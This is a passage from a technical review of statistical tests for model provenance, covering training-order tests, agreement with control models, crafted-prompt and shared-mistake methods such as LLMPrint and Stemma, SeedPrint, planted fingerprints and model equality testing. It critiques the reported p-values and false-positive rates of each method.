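The researchers indexed 18.75% of the data from the first 100,000 batches of the deduplicated Pythia-6.9B, which took 258 gigabytes of disk space. They then generated text from the checkpoint at step 100,000 and from later checkpoints, which stood in for fine-tuned derivatives. The table gives the median p-value over ten trials:

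| Checkpoint that wrote the text | 640,000 tokens | 1.28 million | 6.4 million | 19.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100,000 | 0.30 | 0.025 | 0.0020 | 0.00026 |
| Step 110,000 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| Step 130,000 | – | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.044 |
| Step 143,000 | – | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

According to the paper, the method needs several hundred thousand tokens, which is optimistic because the median p-value was still 0.30 with 640,000 tokens from the unmodified model. At an average of 50 tokens per social media post, 1.28 million tokens is 25,600 posts. Kuditipudi and colleagues accept that the method can't identify a single bot from short posts. They suggest that a developer could use it to estimate what share of the text on a platform comes from its model.

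They also argue that the method withstands considerable fine-tuning, because p-values kept falling with more text even after 30,000 additional steps. The p-values do fall, but none of the later checkpoints in the table reached 0.01 with 19.2 million tokens.

Ordinary text may contain even less of the signal than the researchers' samples, which they produced by prompting the model with 16-token openings from the Pile. Such openings tend to bring out memorized text. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, found that natural sentence prompts reproduce far less training text than such openings. With no prompt, or only one common word, models often reproduced as much or more, but most of that was duplicated licences, code and templates. Text that appears in thousands of training batches carries little information about their order.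 Kuditipudi and colleagues likewise found that their test lost much of its power on unprompted text sampled at low temperature, which makes text less varied by favouring the model's most likely tokens.

### Retraining on reshuffled data

The second method for found text needs far less text but requires some training. The tester starts from a checkpoint near the end of the known model's training and repeats the rest of the run several times, reshuffling the same data each time. The retrained models differ from the known model only because that data came in a different order. If the known model or a derivative wrote the text, the text should be more likely under the known model than under the retrained ones.

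Let $\chi_0$ be the text's average log-likelihood under the known model, and let $\bar\chi$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation over the $k$ retrained versions. The score is

$$z = \frac{\chi_0 - \bar\chi}{s}.$$

Ranking the known model among the retrained versions would give an exact p-value, but getting one as low as 0.01 takes 99 retrained versions. If each repeats 1% of the original training run, together they take about as much compute as training the model again. Kuditipudi and colleagues instead treat $z$ as a draw from a normal distribution, which makes the p-value approximate.

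Most of these experiments used models of about three million parameters, trained on 500,000 short children's stories from the TinyStories dataset. Repeating the last 2% of training was enough to get p-values below 0.001 from as few as 320 tokens. When the text came from an independently trained model, the approximate p-values were conservative, meaning low values occurred no more often than they should.

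Fine-tuning quickly weakens this method, which lost its power once the suspect's developer had fine-tuned on a number of documents equal to 1% of those in the original training run, even with 32,000 tokens of text. Before that point, the tester can improve the results by fine-tuning every comparison model on the found text before scoring it, but this takes substantially more text to make a difference. Repeating a longer part of the training run also helps.

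To test this at a realistic scale, the researchers used OLMo 2, whose developers had run the final phase of training three times on different shuffles of the same 50 billion tokens. One of the three resulting models generated the text, and the other two served as the retrained versions. With 640 tokens, the median approximate p-value was 0.006 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.0014 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

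Those two figures are much too low to take as p-values. With two comparison models, the exact test can't return anything below 1/3. Even if the scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from two numbers is very unreliable, and $z/\sqrt{1.5}$ follows a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which has very heavy tails. The reported 0.0014 corresponds to $z \approx 2.98$, for which that t-distribution gives a p-value of about 0.12. Kuditipudi and colleagues warn that having only two models makes the results more volatile. The experiment is still encouraging, since the text tended to fit the right model best, but it doesn't establish that a few hundred tokens from a large model can give strong statistical evidence.

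### Who holds the training record

Every version of the test needs the transcript, and most developers keep theirs private for commercial reasons or because of copyright claims. Developers can run the test themselves, but outsiders would have to trust the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose that a developer disclose part of the transcript, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles in the training data. If the full order is random, so is the order of any part the developer chose without looking at the order or the suspect's answers. A smaller part gives fewer passages, so the test has less power.

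An outsider also needs to know that the record is genuine. A dishonest developer could query an independent model on 100,000 passages, sort them by the probabilities it assigned, and present the result as a training order that correlates perfectly with that model. Checking the record against the known model would expose this forgery, because the known model's probabilities should correlate with its own training order. But a forger could get around this check by sorting the passages by a mixture of both models' probabilities. A developer can prevent this suspicion by publishing a hash of the record before the suspect model exists.

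Publishing the order itself doesn't make false positives more likely, as long as nobody trains an otherwise unrelated model in that order. It might make evasion easier, since a copier could learn, for instance, which early examples to train on again. Potts leaves open whether a copy can be hidden from the test with little compute, and suggests that recent methods for editing memorized text out of a model's weights might make this possible.

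Some later work, such as *Stemma*, does not need a training record. *Stemma* does assume that neither the suspect model nor its interface has been set up to detect the tester's queries or alter the replies.

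## What do similar outputs and planted or crafted prompts show?

Most developers keep their training order private, so an outsider usually has to work from the models' answers alone. A fine-tuned model keeps much of its parent's behavior, so it should give the same answers as its parent more often than an unrelated model does. But independent models also give some of the same answers, so the tester needs to know how many.

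### Agreement compared with unrelated models

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, estimate that number from control models, which are public models that clearly aren't ancestors of the suspect. Their test needs only text from each model.

1. Draw a few thousand short prompts at random, avoiding those with an obvious next word. Almost any model would continue "To be or not to" with "be".
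2. Send every prompt to the suspect, the known model and the controls, and record the first token of each answer.
3. Compute the share of prompts $\mu$ on which the suspect and the known model give the same token, and the same share $\mu_i$ for the suspect and each control $i$.
4. For each control, use a z-test to check whether $\mu$ is higher than $\mu_i$ by more than the random choice of prompts would explain.
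5. Declare the suspect a derivative only if the known model beats every control, at an overall significance level of 5%.

The researchers tried this on two collections of models from Hugging Face. One was built around 10 pretrained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the other around 57 smaller and more varied ones. For each model, the test had to identify a parent or report finding none. Precision is the share of these parent identifications that were correct, and recall is the share of actual derivatives that the test traced to their parents.

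| Prompts per model | Precision (larger models) | Recall (larger models) | Precision (smaller models) | Recall (smaller models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts raises recall but lowers precision. The null hypothesis is that the known model agrees with the suspect no more often than a control does. Independent models rarely agree with a third model at exactly the same rate, so this hypothesis is often false even when nobody has copied anything, and more prompts make the test more likely to reject it. Suppose an independent model agrees with the suspect on 52% of all possible prompts and the best control agrees on 50%. The p-value would typically be about 0.19 with 1,000 prompts and about 0.002 with 10,000. The second result would be strong evidence of a difference in agreement,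 but not of copying.

Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They can control errors from sampling prompts, but not errors from their two assumptions: that derivatives resemble their parents, and that the controls show how similar unrelated models are. They checked both assumptions by experiment. The true parent was the most similar model in 93% of cases in the larger-model collection and 89% in the other.

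The results depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones. The smaller collection includes models specialised in medicine or code, and two coding models will agree more with each other than with general-purpose controls. Controls can also be too similar to the known model. A control that derives from it or was trained on nearly the same data will agree with a real derivative almost as often as the known model does, and the test will miss the copying.

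Precision rose to almost 100% when the tester named one candidate parent in advance, as an accuser would. Precision may be lower in real disputes, because people tend to accuse a model of copying when it resembles another one, whereas most wrong candidates in a large collection look nothing like the suspect.

### Separate training on the same text

Kuditipudi and colleagues found a pair of models that defeats this approach. EleutherAI trained pythia-1.4b and pythia-1.4b-deduped separately, on the original and the deduplicated Pile. The researchers prompted several models with passages from the Pile and measured how often each agreed with pythia-1.4b:

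| Model | Relationship to pythia-1.4b | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| pythia-1.4b-sft-full | Fine-tune | 0.8205 |
| pythia-1.4b-deduped | Trained separately | 0.7976 |
| pythia1.4B-finetuned-on-lamini-docs | Fine-tune | 0.7714 |
| phi-2 | Closest of ten controls | 0.6453 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Furthest of ten controls | 0.4875 |

The separately trained model falls between the two fine-tunes, so any threshold that accepts both fine-tunes also accepts it. Kuditipudi and colleagues report a p-value of about $10^{-5}$ for this pair, which would wrongly mark one model as a derivative of the other.

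That p-value matches a comparison of 0.7976 with the average and spread of the ten controls' scores, which differs slightly from the published procedure. The published z-test would reject even more strongly, with a p-value of about $10^{-14}$ for the gap between 79.8% and the closest control's 64.5% on 1,000 prompts. The prompts made agreement more likely than usual, because both Pythia models had trained on the Pile. Other prompts might produce a smaller gap.

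Shared data has this effect because a language model's outputs mostly reflect its training text. Two models trained on the same text will estimate similar probabilities for the next word, even if they started from different weights. The controls were trained on other collections, so they show how much agreement comes from training on English in general, but not how much comes from training on the Pile. Fine-tuning reduces agreement, because a copy starts out matching the original exactly and then changes as it trains on new text. In this example, fine-tuning on the Lamini documentation reduced a copy's agreement from 1 to 0.77, while a separate model trained on nearly the same data as the original reached 0.80.

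Token probabilities contain more information than single tokens, but they have the same weakness. Zhu and colleagues measured how far other models' next-token probabilities diverged from those of Llama 2 7B. By this measure, CodeLlama, a fine-tune of Llama 2, was further from Llama 2 7B than two independently trained models were. CodeLlama had trained on another 500 billion tokens to specialise in programming, which greatly changed its predictions. But its hidden units stayed in place, and the weight-based tests easily detected its relationship to Llama 2.

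The best control would be a second version of the known model, trained on the same data with a different random seed, but few developers of large models have one.

### Near-ties between two words

Random prompts mostly show what models have in common. A tester who has the known model's weights can instead look for prompts on which that model behaves unusually, then check whether the suspect model behaves the same way.

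LLMPrint, the method in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, uses prompts chosen so that the known model slightly prefers one of two arbitrary words and finds both much likelier than most alternatives. A derivative should inherit most of these slight preferences, while an independent model should often have the opposite ones. The tester needs the known model's weights to find the prompts, but needs only token probabilities from the suspect, or enough repeated answers to see which word it gives more often.

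If an independent model were equally likely to favour either word in each pair, the number of matches would follow a binomial distribution. The chance of it matching the known model on at least 200 of 300 pairs would be less than one in a hundred million. Real models don't meet this condition exactly, since some words are more common than others and a prompt that favours a word in one model may favour it in another. LLMPrint therefore sets its threshold from the scores of models known to be unrelated. The accuracy of the estimated false positive rate depends on how well those models represent future suspects.

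The researchers tested five base models against 463 fine-tuned and 230 quantized derivatives. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. They report high detection rates and false positive rates close to zero. Most of the derivatives they missed had become much worse at general tasks such as the MMLU exam, which suggests that fine-tuning had changed those models a lot.

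Crafted prompts don't necessarily remove the effect of a shared background. Kuditipudi and colleagues give the example of ProFLingo, an earlier method that also measures responses to crafted prompts. Mistral 7B version 0.2 gave the target response to 70% of the prompts made for version 0.1, more than any fine-tune of version 0.1 did, although Kuditipudi and colleagues describe the two versions as independent. ProFLingo's designers classed such models as "related". That label is reasonable for finding out who made a model, but it doesn't show that somebody copied the model's weights.

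### Shared mistakes

*Stemma* compares the mistakes that models make on multiple-choice questions. Competent models tend to agree on correct answers, so a correct answer is weak evidence of where a model came from. Each question has several wrong answers, and choosing a particular one can be characteristic of one model family.

The tester starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU and keeps 40 that meet these conditions:

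- The known model gives a wrong answer, and mostly gives the same one when the options appear in a different order.
- It gives that answer a clear lead over the other options, so that light fine-tuning is unlikely to change it.
- An unrelated model seldom makes the same mistake.

The tester then asks the suspect model each question four times, reordering the options each time, and needs only its text output. The score is the share of the 160 answers that match the known model's mistakes.

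The researchers evaluated the method on 56 public models in seven families, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. With false positives capped at 1%, it detected 87.8% of the related pairs. Its AUC was 0.967, compared with 0.751 for 40 questions chosen at random, so most of the method's advantage comes from choosing the questions well.

They ran other methods on the same pairs and sent the prompts in two ways. In the realistic version, chat models received each prompt inside their usual chat template, which marks the user's message and may add instructions. In the other version, every model received the bare prompt.

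| Method | AUC with chat templates | AUC with bare prompts | Detected at 1% false positives, with chat templates | Detected at 1% false positives, with bare prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token agreement (Nikolić and colleagues) | 0.556 | 0.988 | 19.4% | 81.6% |
| LLMPrint, reduced version | 0.516 | 0.625 | 7.1% | 8.2% |
| *Stemma* | 0.967 | 0.965 | 87.8% | 89.8% |

Token agreement had the highest AUC with bare prompts but was little better than guessing with chat templates. Many comparisons paired a base model that continued the prompt with a chat model that replied to it, so their first words differed even when one was a fine-tune of the other. Multiple-choice questions avoid this because both models must choose from the same four options. Customers of a commercial chatbot can't remove its template, so the results with templates are more relevant to a dispute.

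The comparison isn't entirely fair to the other methods. For token agreement, the researchers used the raw agreement rate without the control models. They also ran LLMPrint with a third of its usual word pairs and a fifth of the usual effort to find each prompt, because they estimated the full version would take more than 240 GPU-days.

*Stemma* remained accurate when the researchers added system prompts, role-play instructions, requests for step-by-step reasoning and retrieved documents to the suspect model's input, and when they varied the randomness of its output. Across 1,260 pairs, the method detected 93.5% of the related ones at the same false positive rate.

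The 1% figure has a narrower basis than 672 pairs would suggest, because seven families can be paired in only 21 ways. The other unrelated pairs repeat these pairings with different derivatives. Three of the families are Qwen models, which makes the benchmark harder, but it includes no models trained separately on nearly identical data, as the two Pythias were. Such models might well make the same mistakes, especially on questions where the training text is wrong or misleading.

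It's also unclear how the method would treat distillation. The benchmark's distilled models all started from the weights of their assigned family, so they count as ordinary derivatives. A student that started from fresh weights could still learn its teacher's mistakes from the teacher's answers. A high score would then be evidence of a link between the models, but not of copied weights.

These results also depend on the suspect model's provider not knowing which questions the tester will ask and not having adapted the model or its interface to evade them. The provider may know how the method works. The researchers acknowledge that a provider could change how its model answers questions of this kind, because the candidate questions come from one public exam. They suggest using several datasets or privately written questions. They also say that a score from their method should not be the sole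 basis for an accusation.

### Does the random seed affect behaviour?

Models trained on the same text may agree for that reason alone, so a trace of the initial random weights would be better evidence of common origin. Li, Tong and colleagues (*Transformers Are Born Biased*, 2026) found that such a trace exists before training. They gave untrained models sequences of random tokens and recorded which token each model predicted next. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, an unbiased model would predict each one about 0.002% of the time. One untrained model with 1.2 billion parameters predicted the same token for 10.2% of the sequences, and changing the random seed changed which token it predicted most often.

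The bias arises mainly in the MLPs. Their activation functions treat positive and negative numbers differently, which pushes the internal vectors for unrelated inputs towards a common direction. The random weights determine that direction, and the attention layers strengthen the effect.

Training changes the favourite tokens because it directly adjusts the predictions. The researchers therefore look for the trace one step earlier, in the vector that the last block produces. Their method, SeedPrint, gives both models the same sequences of random vectors in place of ordinary text. It finds the positions in this vector with the highest average values in both models. For each position, it computes a rank correlation between the two models' values across all the inputs. Models with a common origin should have correlations slightly above zero.

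SeedPrint measures behaviour, but it isn't a black-box method because the tester needs the weights or a provider willing to run the calculation. The test supplies arbitrary vectors to the model and reads the output of the last block, whereas an ordinary interface accepts only text and doesn't return that output. The method can use the scores for all vocabulary tokens instead, but it still needs the vector inputs.

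To simulate independent models, the researchers fill two tables of the same size as the models' outputs with independent, normally distributed random numbers and repeat the same steps. They then use a standard statistical test to check whether the real correlations are higher than the simulated ones. To check the simulation, they compare about 2,500 pairs of untrained models and find that the correlations follow a bell curve centred on zero.

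This null distribution is an approximation that could make the p-values too small. Every column in the simulated tables is independent of the others, but the positions in a real model's output vector tend to vary together, so their correlations may contain less separate evidence than the test assumes. The check with untrained models also can't measure how similar two independent models might become by learning from the same text.

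The researchers trained small models in two architectures from four seeds, using the same data in the same order, and compared models trained from one seed with the untrained weights from another. None of the eight p-values from the t-test was below their threshold of 0.01, but three were between 0.026 and 0.036. If the p-values were uniform and independent, three or more out of eight would fall below 0.05 less than 1% of the time. The comparisons share models, so this estimate is only a rough guide, but it is a reason to distrust borderline results. Two comparisons between trained models from different seeds gave p-values of 0.94 and 0.73.

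SeedPrint also detected five derivatives of Llama 2 7B:

| Derivative | Tokens of further training | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | $1.3 \times 10^{-41}$ |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | $1.5 \times 10^{-96}$ |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | $4.1 \times 10^{-100}$ |
| Meditron | 48 billion | $5.2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| CodeLlama | 500 billion | $2.0 \times 10^{-3}$ |

The signal was much weaker in the two models with the most further training. A tester who has the weights would learn more by matching hidden units, which detects CodeLlama far more clearly. SeedPrint also depends on the order of positions in the vectors, so someone could defeat it by rearranging a copied model. SeedPrint's results are mainly useful as evidence that the seed leaves a lasting trace in how a model processes its input, though nobody has yet shown how to detect that trace from ordinary text.

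### Planted fingerprints

A developer can plant a secret in a model before releasing it, such as a random string or an unusual response to a particular prompt. To test a suspect model, the developer sends it the right prompt and checks the answer. This test needs only text output and a few queries. Shared training data can't cause a false match unless it contains the secret.

A random secret also gives a guarantee that natural similarities can't. If the developer picks a string of $b$ random bits and tests $N$ independent models, allowing each of them $G$ guesses, the expected number of false positives is at most

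$$\frac{N\,G}{2^b}.$$

With a 32-bit string and one guess for each of the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, that is about 0.0004. With 1,000 guesses per model, it rises to 0.43, which is too high. A 64-bit string would lower it to about one in ten billion. The developer doesn't need controls or any knowledge of the suspect's training.

The guarantee holds only if the developer chose the secret at random and kept it private. It doesn't cover a made-up phrase, because nobody knows how often an independent model would produce it. Nikolić and colleagues observe that most planting methods lack provable guarantees and that their designers usually establish reliability by experiment. In a dispute, the developer also has to show that the secret existed before the suspect model did, for instance by publishing a hash of it at release.

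The need for secrecy limits how often a developer can use a fingerprint. Showing the prompt and response to a court or the public would tell every other copier what to remove, and a model later trained on the published exchange could produce a false match. A developer who expects several disputes could plant several fingerprints and reveal them one at a time.

The biggest drawback is that the developer has to plant the secret before release, so Meta can't add one to the copies of Llama 2 that people have already downloaded. Planting can also make the model slightly worse. Further training may weaken or erase the secret, and Kuditipudi and colleagues cite work showing that fine-tuning often destroys watermarks, which are patterns a model leaves in its text. Failing to find the secret is therefore weak evidence that a model is independent.

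Dataset inference, another method that Kuditipudi and colleagues discuss, doesn't alter the finished model. The developer sets aside a random sample of the data before training and later checks whether the suspect model predicts the training examples better than the ones left out. The developer has to keep the sample private, because a copier who had it could train on it and remove the difference. If the developer published only the training examples, an independent model trained on them would show the same difference.

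### Is this exactly the model the provider names?

Customers who pay a company to run an open-weight model may want to know whether they are getting that model unchanged. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) designed a test for this in *Model Equality Testing*. Its null hypothesis is $P = Q$, where $P$ is the probability distribution of answers from the published weights and $Q$ is the distribution of answers from the company's interface.

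The tester sends the same prompts to both, collects several answers to each, and counts the positions at which pairs of answers have the same token. If the distributions are the same, two answers from different sources should match about as often as two from the same source. The test statistic estimates

$$\mathbb{E}[k(p, p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(q, q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p, q)],$$

where $k$ counts the matching positions, $p$ and $p'$ are answers from the published weights, and $q$ and $q'$ are answers from the interface. To get a p-value, the tester can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two groups and recompute the statistic. This is valid because it makes no difference which source an answer came from if the distributions are equal.

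Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the published model returns "yes" 80% of the time while the interface returns "yes" 60% of the time. Two answers from the published model match with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Two from the interface match with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, and one from each match with probability $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56$. The statistic is $0.68 + 0.52 - 2 \times 0.56 = 0.08$, and with enough answers the test will reject the hypothesis that the two answer distributions are equal.

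The same 0.08 could arise if the provider is running either a fine-tune that outputs "yes" less often than its parent or an independent model that happens to output "yes" 60% of the time. Both differ from the published model by the same amount, so the test can't distinguish them.

Gao and colleagues found this in practice. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with altered versions of itself and with other models, at a significance level of 5%:

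| Compared with Llama 3.1 8B | Relationship | Share of tests that rejected equality |
|---|---|---|
| The same model stored in 4 bits per weight | Dependent | 100% |
| The same model with watermarked text | Dependent | 32% |
| The same model stored in 8 bits per weight | Dependent | 7% |
| OLMo 7B | Independent | 100% |

The test rejected equality every time for both the 4-bit copy and OLMo. A tester who thought a suspect was equally likely to be a 4-bit copy or an independent model should therefore still think so after a rejection. The test also rejected equality more than half the time when Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned with a single pass through 1,000 examples. So if Moonshot used the test to compare Kimi K2.5 with Cursor's Composer 2, it would almost certainly find a difference, even though one was built from the other.

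The size of the difference isn't a reliable guide either. The researchers estimated the distances between 13 models and found that those from one family tended to be closer together than those of similar size. They suggest that training data may be the reason, which is also why the two Pythia models agree so often. When they tested 31 interfaces that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 differed significantly from Meta's published weights, where chance would produce one or two. Some were further from those weights than a different model would be.

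Failing to reject equality can be more informative, if the test had enough answers to detect an independent model. In the table, OLMo never passed as Llama 3.1 8B, so a suspect that passed would probably be that model or something very close to it. The 8-bit copy usually passed, so the test can't confirm that a provider has left the model unchanged.

The same test can help an examiner confirm that weights submitted for inspection are the ones a public product uses, as long as both run with the same system prompt and sampling settings. If the answers differ, the examiner should ask about numerical precision and other changes before concluding that the developer submitted the wrong model.
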